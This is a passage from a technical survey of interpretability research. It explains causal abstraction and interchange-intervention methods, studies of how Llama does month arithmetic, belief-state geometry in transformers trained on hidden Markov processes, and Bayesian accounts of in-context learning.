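In the addition example with base input [1, 3, 5], a surrogate might place the partial sum of the first two numbers, 4, in L3 and the third number, 5, in another neuron, L1. The input [2, 2, 7] has the same partial sum, so its L3 activation can replace the base's. The input [8, 0, 5] has the same third number, so its L1 activation can replace the base's. If the surrogate is right, the network still outputs 9. If L3 instead holds the sum of the second and third numbers and L1 holds the first, the network adds 9 and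 8 and outputs 17.

*Causal Abstraction* sets out the full procedure, which works backwards from the output. For each connection in the surrogate's graph, the program picks a random input that gives the relevant variable the same value as the base does. For each connection the surrogate leaves out, it picks any input. For instance, the third number may be connected to L3 in the network but is not connected to the partial sum in the surrogate, so L3 receives a third number from an unrelated input. The program repeats these steps until it reaches the input layer.

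Researchers then measure how much of the network's performance survives, often as the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{baseline}} - \ell_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\ell_{\text{baseline}} - \ell_{\text{network}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss of outputs that carry no information about the input. If the baseline loss is 2.2, the untouched network's loss is 0.2, and the scrubbed network's loss is 0.6, the share is 1.6/2.0, or 80%.

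Because scrubbing disturbs every connection, a surrogate can't score well by describing one part of the network correctly and ignoring another part that matters. But scrubbing uses the surrogate only to sort inputs into groups, and doesn't test what the output would be if a variable had a different value. A surrogate with too much detail can therefore still score well. Suppose L3 holds only the sum of the first and second numbers, but the surrogate represents them as stored there separately. The replacement inputs then have to match the base on both numbers, so their sums match too and the output stays the same. Trying to swap the first number alone would expose the mistake, because no part of L3 holds it.

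### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to choose between two surrogate models of how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, so Llama might start at August and move six steps around the circle to reach the right month, February. Alternatively, it might reach the same month by adding 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and then converting the result, 14, to February.

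The researchers also asked about weekdays and hours, and included plain additions such as "6+8=". When the steps covered no more than one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

They first used DAS to find where Llama combines the two inputs. For example, if a swap inserts the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should be December. At the last token of the prompt, such swaps had an IIA above 95% just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer rose to 100%. Llama therefore appears to combine the inputs in this MLP. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, which was already evidence against movement around a circle.

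Swaps between tasks gave a more direct test. If Llama computes 14 before it outputs February, its state after "6+8=" should be usable in a question about months. Feucht and colleagues inserted the state from additions into month questions, and Llama output the month that matched the sum about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a swap. The rate of matching answers was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks.

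They also made the swap in the other direction, from a month question into an addition. On a circle of months, 3 and 15 are the same point, March, while ordinary addition keeps them distinct until the final conversion to a month. After the swap, Llama gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. It gave different outputs for 3 and 15, and it never output a month. The circle surrogate can't explain these results, because an answer stored only as March would not distinguish 3 from 15.

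The same swaps helped locate some of Llama's errors. When Llama got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the inserted state still produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. Llama had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Finally, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of the total there, that write to the directions DAS had identified for the sum. Setting those 28 to zero reduced accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, the cycle of 2 separates odd sums from even ones, and the cycle of 10 tracks the last digit. None of the cycles has length 7, 12 or 24, which weekdays, months and hours would need.

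The addition surrogate covers only part of the process. The researchers did not study how Llama turns a sum of 14 into February, or test questions that require counting backwards.

### Finding the location faster

DAS learns directions at one location, so a researcher who doesn't know where to look has to train it at many layers and tokens. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search by comparing the effects of swaps in the surrogate with the effects of swaps in the network. In the addition example, inserting the partial sum from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5] raises the surrogate's output by 5, from 9 to 14. Inserting the third number instead raises it by 1. If swapping a neuron raises the network's output by 5 on this pair, and matches the surrogate's change on many other pairs, the neuron probably holds the partial sum.

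PLOT records these effects as a vector $u_i$ for each surrogate variable and a vector $v_j$ for each candidate location. It then matches the two sets with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. In the basic version, each variable has the same total weight to distribute, each location has the same total weight to receive, and PLOT chooses weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that minimise

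$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

plus a term that spreads the weights out and speeds up the calculation. When many locations may be irrelevant, another version lets them receive little or no weight. PLOT picks the locations with the largest weights, chooses the strength of the intervention on separate examples, and measures IIA on a third set. It can first choose a layer and then search within it, or it can hand the chosen layer to DAS.

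Chang and colleagues compared these options on three tasks. The first was the task with two pairs of objects. In the second, a recurrent network added two four-bit binary numbers, and the surrogate's variables were the carries. In the third, Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions about the colours of things. The surrogate had one variable for the position of the correct option and another for its letter.

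| Task | Method | IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | PLOT | 0.993 | 3.9 seconds |
| | DAS everywhere | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT | 0.936 | 20 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.991 | 15 seconds |
| | DAS everywhere | 0.991 | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| | DAS everywhere | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

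Using PLOT to guide DAS saved most of the time with little or no loss of accuracy. On multiple choice, PLOT alone did better than the full DAS search on the letter (0.958 against 0.870) but much worse on the position (0.764 against 0.922), a difference the average doesn't show. PLOT's answer for the binary adder was also easy to check. In an example run, its two-stage version placed each carry in the network's state right after the pair of bits that produces it.

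### When the swapped value is a belief

A partial sum or a price check has a definite value that a network can compute from its input. In the infection example from the opening section, one positive test doesn't establish whether the patient is infected, so the network can only represent how likely infection is.

Suppose a network stores its belief that someone is infected, which is 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one. A researcher inserts the stored value from a negative run into a positive one. If the researcher has matched the activation with the infection itself, the swap counts as do(X = −), which sets the infection to absent, and the surrogate predicts that the next test will be positive with probability 0.2. But the network now holds a belief of 0.2, so its forecast is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The surrogate therefore needs a variable for the belief instead of the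 infection. In that surrogate, only the last step, from the forecast to the next result, is random.

IIA would not detect this mistake if it compared only the most likely answers. A negative result is the more likely answer under both forecasts, 0.2 and 0.32, so the wrong surrogate would match on this swap. Comparing the whole distributions shows the difference, a KL divergence of 0.040.

Another check is to swap states between two runs in which different test results lead to the same belief. For example, one positive result leads to the same belief about the patient as two positives and one negative, because the extra positive and the negative cancel out. Swapping the states should therefore leave the next forecast unchanged. If the forecast changes, the location holds something besides the belief, such as the number of tests so far, and the network uses it.

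*Causal Abstraction* leaves probability out, since its authors were mainly interested in deterministic networks. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, give a definition that includes it. They describe each mechanism as a table of probabilities and require, for a question $Q_C$ put to the surrogate and the matching question $Q_N$ put to the network,

$$\tau_{\text{out}} \circ Q_N = Q_C \circ \tau_{\text{in}}$$

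The circle means "applied after". A question might be "what is the distribution of the output, given this input and this setting of the belief?" Both sides of the equation are then distributions, and they must be equal.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of matching the questions. One starts from the surrogate's variables and maps each to the part of the network to set. The other starts from particular changes to the network and maps each to its meaning in the surrogate, which is useful when many activation patterns stand for the same value. They also define a stronger condition, which requires every mechanism of the surrogate to match its own piece of the network. In the infection example, the steps from evidence to belief and from belief to forecast would have to match separately. They leave open how often typical examples meet this condition.

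Muratore and Mathis (2026) put the comparison of distributions into practice in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They observe that IIA uses only the surrogate's output after a swap, not the steps that produced it. The researcher therefore needs to supply only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should affect them. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the option letters in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's probabilities, position by position. If Gemma gives the second option 82% in the source, it should give the second option 82% in the base after the swap, even if the letters differ.

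The training targets come from the network's own probabilities. Let $t$ be the target distribution, $q$ the distribution over the listed answers after the swap, and $Z$ the total probability that the network gives to the list. The full loss is

$$H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q) - \log Z$$

where $H(t)$ is the entropy of the target, which the directions can't change. The KL term penalises wrong proportions among the listed answers, and the last term penalises probability outside the list. In most of their experiments, Muratore and Mathis dropped the last term.

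On a public benchmark for locating causal variables, the method did about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training. It had an advantage on natural science questions, where nobody can write a short program that finds the answers. Gemma answered about 80% of the training questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained directions toward different targets and tested how well a swap reproduced the source's probabilities and answers.

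| Training target | KL divergence from the source's probabilities | Source's answer reproduced when Gemma had it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's probabilities | 0.020 | 85.9% |
| Gemma's most likely answer | 0.117 | 79.3% |
| The correct answer | 0.090 | 72.1% |

A swap transfers whatever state the network is in, including a mistaken or uncertain one, whereas a correct answer describes the task. The directions trained on correct answers scored slightly higher on the benchmark's own measure (71.5% against 70.0%), but that measure counts agreement with the correct answer. The method can find where a variable is, but it doesn't test any explanation of how the network computed it, because a list of answers and a swapping rule don't specify how the network works out the position.

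It can also set a variable to a value that no source run supplies, such as an even split between two options. A learned matrix converts the difference between the requested and current log-odds into a change along the trained directions. On the colour questions, Gemma gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. For requests that spread probability over several options, the average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the request and the result was 0.10. The distance was 0.18 after swapping in the nearest available source and 0.44 with no change.

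The carry in two-digit addition was harder to control. Gemma gave the requested answer 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method also saves the researcher little work here, because listing the two possible answers, the sum with the carry and the sum without it, requires doing the addition.

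## Reading beliefs about hidden causes from a transformer, since 2024

In the infection example, the hidden cause stays the same as evidence comes in, but in a hidden Markov model it changes over time. At each step, the hidden state produces a token and then changes or stays the same, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This is a Bayesian network whose graph is a chain of hidden states, each with an arrow to one observed token. Researchers can train a transformer on the tokens alone, then look in its residual stream for the posterior over the hidden state.

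### One step of the update

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3; otherwise they emit "0". An observer who starts with even odds and reads a "1" should raise the belief in A to 0.40/0.55 = 0.727. The state may then change, so the belief for the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The probability of another "1" is 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

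One formula covers both the evidence and the possible change of state. Let $\eta$ be the row of beliefs, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. Then

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of the token. For a "1" in the example, the matrix has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Even odds give (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.682, 0.318).

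Unlike with the biased coin, the order of the tokens matters here. A "1" followed by a "0" leaves the belief in A at 0.404, while a "0" followed by a "1" leaves it at 0.505, because the state has had more time to change since the older token. A network that only counted ones and zeros would miss this difference.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) proposed that a transformer trained on data from a process with hidden states represents the full belief about the current state, and found that a linear map could recover this belief. Their main test used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The token matches the new state with probability 0.85. If all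 three states are equally likely at first, one token raises the belief in the matching state from 1/3 to 0.85.

Three beliefs that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has a fixed rule for moving the point toward a corner. Applying the three rules repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal, a pattern made of smaller, distorted copies of itself.

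The transformer had four layers, each with one attention head, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Shai and colleagues recorded its activations $a$ on every possible input of up to ten tokens, then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that brought $Wa + c$ closest to the exact beliefs. The resulting points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

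Regression looks for the shape the researcher wants, so some of the resemblance could be an artefact. Shai and colleagues ran three controls:

- They repeated the fit at earlier points in training, much like the untrained-network control, and found that the fractal emerged gradually.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, and it still placed the other 80% correctly.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the fitted points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

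These controls show that the information is present, but Mess3 is an easy case. If $p$ is the correct probability that the next token is the one matching a given state, the belief in that state is (p − 0.114)/0.659. Any network that predicts well must therefore produce probabilities that determine the belief, whatever method it uses.

The other process, RRXOR, is more demanding. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit of a group, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But a good predictor still has to remember the first bit, because the third depends on it. Two different beliefs can therefore imply the same prediction for the next bit.

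An observer of the RRXOR process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state. A linear map recovered these beliefs from the activations of all layers together, but not from any single layer. The distances between the decoded beliefs matched those between the exact beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions, so the activations contained information that wasn't needed to predict the next token.

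A transformer doesn't have to represent beliefs about hidden causes linearly to predict well. Shai and colleagues mention one whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so. They also say that they did not directly test whether their networks use the decoded beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact formula computes each belief from the previous one. Attention works differently, by reading all the earlier positions at once and adding up a contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do under this restriction. Their constrained belief at position $d$ is

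$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each token adds the correction it would justify if it were the only evidence.

In the two-state example, a "1" adds 0.182 to the belief in A, and this contribution is multiplied by 0.8 with each further step. After two "1"s the constrained belief is 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827, while the exact belief is 0.781. After four "1"s the constrained belief is 1.04, which can't be a probability, so a later part of the network has to correct the result.

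Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the constrained formula over a middle range of settings. After the MLP, the activations matched the exact beliefs. The researchers have no formula for how the MLP turns the first pattern into the second.

The theory also predicts that the attention weight on a token $n$ steps back is proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, whatever the token is, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With $x$ = 0.15, for example, the weight should fall by 45% per step. The trained networks followed this pattern. The vectors that attention adds also pointed toward the corners of the triangle, one corner for each token, as predicted. However, the embedding vectors for the first two positions had the opposite sign from the predicted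 one, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ is negative, so a token's influence should alternate between positive and negative as it gets further back in the sequence. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. In these cases, one-head transformers learned a distorted version of the belief geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed both problems. The two heads pushed in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern. This result supports the surrogate more strongly than a good linear fit does, because the surrogate explains why adding a head matters.

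The experiment also shows that a surrogate can match the decoded beliefs at every position and still be wrong about how the network computes them. In a one-layer transformer, attention takes the token embeddings as input, not the beliefs formed at earlier positions, so overwriting the belief at position 5 can't affect the belief at position 6. A surrogate in which each belief produces the next would wrongly predict an effect. Deeper transformers could compute each belief from the previous one or from the tokens.

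### Five hidden causes at once

If the data have several hidden causes, the network could represent a separate belief about each cause or a single joint belief over all combinations of their states. For five causes with three states each, separate beliefs take ten numbers, two per cause, because the probabilities for each cause have to add up to 1. A joint belief covers 243 combinations and takes 242 numbers for the same reason.

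Keeping a separate belief about each cause is enough if the causes are independent given the tokens so far, but otherwise it loses information. Suppose two infections are independent and a patient has each with probability 0.5. A perfect test is positive if the patient has at least one. After a positive result, the probability of each infection is 2/3. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives a probability of 1/9 that the patient has neither, even though the test ruled that out.

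Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were "Bloch walks", whose internal states also vary in two dimensions but are not ordinary probabilities. At each step, the five processes' symbols combined into one of 432 tokens. The token labels did not show that each token had parts.

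Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. Training reduced this to 11, close to the 10 needed to represent separate beliefs and far below the 135 needed for a joint belief. The main transformers' residual streams had only 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint belief, but larger transformers with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied that process's symbols and held the other four sequences fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only slightly. The factoring persisted when the processes formed a chain, with each depending on the outputs of those before it. Keeping a separate belief about each process still loses no information in that case.

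Shai and colleagues then made separate beliefs inadequate by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. A reader can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five processes. The transformers' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With heavier noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the transformers predicted better. They conclude that transformers have a bias toward separate beliefs, even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

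The required outputs may partly explain this. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one for each process, and the correct log-probabilities vary in at most 12 directions. Training only for good outputs could therefore lead a network to use few dimensions in its last layer. As with Mess3 alone, each process's belief corresponds exactly to its next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment can't fully separate beliefs from predictions.

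### Triangles in a language model

Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so researchers can't compute exact beliefs to fit to a large language model's activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for the shapes that beliefs should form, such as triangles and tetrahedra.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 16,384 features. Levinson grouped features that write to similar parts of the residual stream, then fitted a shape with at least three corners to each group. A point's position in the shape gives a weight for each corner, and the weights add up to 1, as the probabilities in a belief do. Thirteen groups passed the screening, compared with three when Levinson assigned features to groups at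 random.

As a check, Levinson applied the method to a small transformer trained on the same kind of five-part process that Shai and colleagues used. The method found all five parts without prior information about what they were, although the $R^2$ values of the fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

A triangle alone doesn't show that the model holds a belief, because three features that each respond to a different kind of text could also produce one. Levinson therefore tested whether the corner weights predicted next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape, and none of the random groups did.

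The group with the clearest result had 26 features. Near the corners, its weights reached an average $R^2$ of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the best single feature. Levinson points out that a group this large might combine several unrelated distinctions rather than track one hidden variable. The random groups were also large (17 to 51 features) but had no such advantage, which is some evidence against this explanation. But nobody could say clearly what the corners of the 26-feature group meant.

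### Exact posteriors and other architectures

The networks trained on Mess3 could learn one process and apply it every time. In the hidden Markov task that Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, each sequence came from a new process with five states and five symbols. The sequence began with a description of that process, which the network had to use to make its predictions.

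The main score was the error in entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is. A wrong prediction can have the right entropy, because predictions of 80–20 and 20–80 have the same entropy. So Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact predictions, which was only 0.00011.

A transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. The error grew smoothly with length, to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50, which suggests that the model uses a method that doesn't depend on the training length. A version trained without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 symbols, but its error was 0.56 bits at 30 and 1.79 at 50.

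They also compared four architectures, including Mamba, a recurrent design in which the current input determines what is kept in the state. In the elimination task, the network learns a hidden one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and each revealed pair rules out one answer for the remaining inputs. In the recall task, the network reads a list of pairs and must then give the partner of a requested item.

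| Architecture | Elimination, error in bits | Hidden Markov, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to three abilities: gathering evidence about something fixed, updating a belief about something that changes, and retrieving a stored item by its content. They say transformers have all three and LSTMs have only the first.

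The numbers should be read with caution, because training choices made far more difference than the choice between a transformer and Mamba. On the hidden Markov task, the transformer in the table had about 650 times the error of the specially trained one, even though they were almost the same size. Other recurrent networks have tracked changing states successfully, including those of Hennig and colleagues and of Kuo and colleagues. Shai and colleagues could decode all five of their processes from LSTMs too. In all of those experiments, the rules stayed the same from one sequence to the next, so the LSTM's problem here may have been using a new description for each sequence.

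In the transformer trained on elimination, the attention outputs formed a curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. Entropy measures how uncertain the network should be, but doesn't identify which answers remain possible. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, which shows that the network needs every layer but not whether any particular layer represents a belief.

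### A theorem about every set of weights

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) makes a much broader claim, that each layer of a sigmoid transformer carries out one round of belief propagation on some graph, whatever the transformer's weights are. Coppola proves this with a computer-checked proof. A sigmoid transformer is one whose MLPs use the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. Belief propagation is an algorithm in which each node of a graph updates its belief by combining messages from its neighbours. On graphs without loops, it eventually gives exact posteriors.

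Coppola calls the proof "definitional", because the graph is built from the network's weights so that the two calculations match. The theorem holds for a transformer with random weights as well as for a trained one. No experiment on a sigmoid transformer could contradict it, so it can't serve as a hypothesis about what a particular network has learned. The graph's nodes are also token positions, not named causes such as an infection.

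Another of Coppola's theorems is easier to turn into a test. A sigmoid transformer that computes exact posteriors for every input on a specified graph must combine evidence by giving equal weight to the log-odds from two neighbours, and its attention must pick out those neighbours. Researchers could look for this structure in trained weights.

Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters directly on the exact posteriors for graphs with two variables and one connection, and compared only its outputs with the exact answers. On 2,000 new graphs, they differed by an average of 0.00075. The lookup network from the infection example would also pass this test. The transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, instead of the sigmoid, and Coppola concedes that its internal steps need not be those of belief propagation. Further experiments on graphs with loops ran belief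 propagation itself, not a transformer.

### Which studies changed the belief

Shai and colleagues, in two papers, and Piotrowski and colleagues compared activations or weights with theory while varying the tokens, the data or the design of the network. None of these papers reports overwriting a decoded belief and measuring the effect on the network's output. Agarwal and colleagues removed layers and attention heads, and Coppola compared only outputs.

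In the two-state example, an intervention could replace the belief after a "1", 0.682, with the belief after a "0", 0.278. The predicted probability of another "1" should then fall from 0.641 to 0.439. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that includes similar interventions on transformers trained on known processes. A proposed set of states must predict how the process moves between states on new data, and changing the state inside the network must alter the network's predictions as expected.

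*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), a companion paper by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, reports a direction in the activations of Pythia-410M, a small language model, that followed the entropy of the exact posterior. Shifting the activations along this direction slightly improved the match with the Bayesian entropy curve, while shifts along random directions did almost nothing. But removing the direction from one layer did not consistently hurt performance more than removing a random direction. The model may hold the same information in other layers or directions, or it may hardly use this direction.

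Levinson also intervened on Gemma by pushing its activations toward one corner of a shape. Another language model then judged whether the resulting text fitted that corner's description. The best group scored 0.419 and seemed to track grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. But one of the random groups scored 0.358, higher than all but one of the real groups tested.

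Even with the best group, the judge recognised the second-person corner only 7% of the time in text that Levinson hadn't altered. The group's weights predicted next tokens well only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be divided between possibilities, they did worse than a single feature. Levinson treats the results as preliminary and says confirming them will require text for which researchers know the value of the hidden variable.

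## Bayesian models fitted to a transformer's predictions, since 2023

Bayes' rule gives a definite answer only with a prior, the probabilities assumed before any evidence arrives. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared network memory with exact solutions whose prior was obvious, because every training episode drew a new coin from a known distribution. If training reuses a limited set of coins, two priors are reasonable, since a network might learn either the biases of those particular coins or the distribution they came from. These priors lead to different predictions, so researchers can fit Bayesian models to a transformer's outputs and see which prior it seems to use, without decoding beliefs from its activations.

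### Two priors for one training set

Suppose all the training sequences come from two coins, whose probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, were originally picked at random between 0 and 1. The memorising predictor treats these two coins as the only possible sources of a new sequence. The sequence heads-heads-tails has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 with the 0.8 coin and 0.032 with the other. The predictor therefore gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.8, and its forecast for heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The generalising predictor treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Like the exact coin solution from 2020, it starts the counts of heads and tails at 1, so its forecast is 3/5 = 0.6.

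The two predictors differ more on a coin that was not in the training data. If such a coin lands heads 60 times in 100, the memorising predictor assigns nearly all probability to the 0.8 coin and predicts heads with probability 0.8. The generalising predictor gives 61/102, or about 0.6. On sequences from the two training coins, however, no predictor has a lower average loss than the memorising one, so training should favour it.

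Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with transformers trained on linear regression. Each task has a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The transformer sees up to 16 pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicts each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. The researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ task vectors from a Gaussian distribution and used only those in training. Both Bayesian predictors estimate $w$ and multiply the estimate by the new $x$. The memorising predictor averages the $M$ training vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far:

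$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the pairs while pulling the estimate toward zero:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

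where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, and $y$ lists their outputs.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression and predicted new tasks much better than the memorising predictor did, but its loss on the training tasks was higher than necessary. Additional training moved the transformer toward memorising when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and toward ridge regression when it was above.

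Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memorisation of so many vectors could explain the transformer's behaviour. They replaced each vector in the memorising predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They call its behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training distribution. But ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian predictor, with a Gaussian prior over all possible tasks.

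### A weighted average with three fitted numbers

Between the two extremes, a transformer's predictions match neither predictor exactly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled them as a weighted average. If $M$ and $G$ are the memorising and generalising predictions, the surrogate predicts

$$w\,M + (1 - w)\,G$$

where $w$ now stands for the weight on memorising. Their main idea is to treat this weight as a posterior belief, as though training were itself Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds of $w$ are

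$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

The first term is the evidence for memorising, where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. A neural network learns less from each additional step, because its loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, roughly $1/n^{\alpha}$ at step $n$. The sum of these contributions grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$.

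The second term is the prior, which favours simple predictors. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the predictors' complexities in bits, and a predictor with complexity $K$ gets a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. A predictor's true complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it. This cannot be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and used the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its file grows with $D$.

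Some made-up numbers show how the terms interact. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma\,\Delta L$ be 0.1, so that the evidence is $0.1\sqrt{N}$.

| Training steps | Weight on memorising if the complexity term is 10 | Weight if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | below 0.001 |
| 22,500 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | above 0.999 | 0.5 |

Early in training, the prior dominates and the network generalises. Eventually the evidence outweighs the prior and the network memorises. This sequence is known as transient generalisation. Doubling the complexity term here quadruples the time to the crossover. Adding tasks also makes the generalising and memorising predictors more similar, which shrinks $\Delta L$ and delays the crossover further.

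The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, the transformer predicts the type of the next ball drawn from an urn, which extends the coin example to more than two outcomes. The second is linear regression. In the third, the transformer reads a list of noisy items with labels and must label a final item that matches one of them. The memorising predictor compares the final item with items stored from training, while the generalising predictor compares it with those in the list.

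For each combination of settings, such as network width and sequence length, the researchers trained 11 transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They mapped the results by training steps and number of tasks, fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80% of the points, and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 such maps, the surrogate's predictions matched the transformers' with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 on regression, an agreement of 0.92 on classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns. An earlier method that fits a separate weight at every point would need more than 900 weights for many of the maps. All three parameters were necessary, and without $\alpha$, for example, the surrogate memorised much too soon.

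Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the fitted weight $w$ with a transformer's relative distance from the two predictors, which is 0 if its outputs match $G$ and 1 if they match $M$. The correlations were 0.98 or 0.99 on every kind of task, but they add little evidence beyond the fit itself. If a transformer's output is exactly $wM + (1-w)G$, its relative distance under squared error is also $w$, so a good fit to the outputs nearly guarantees a high correlation.

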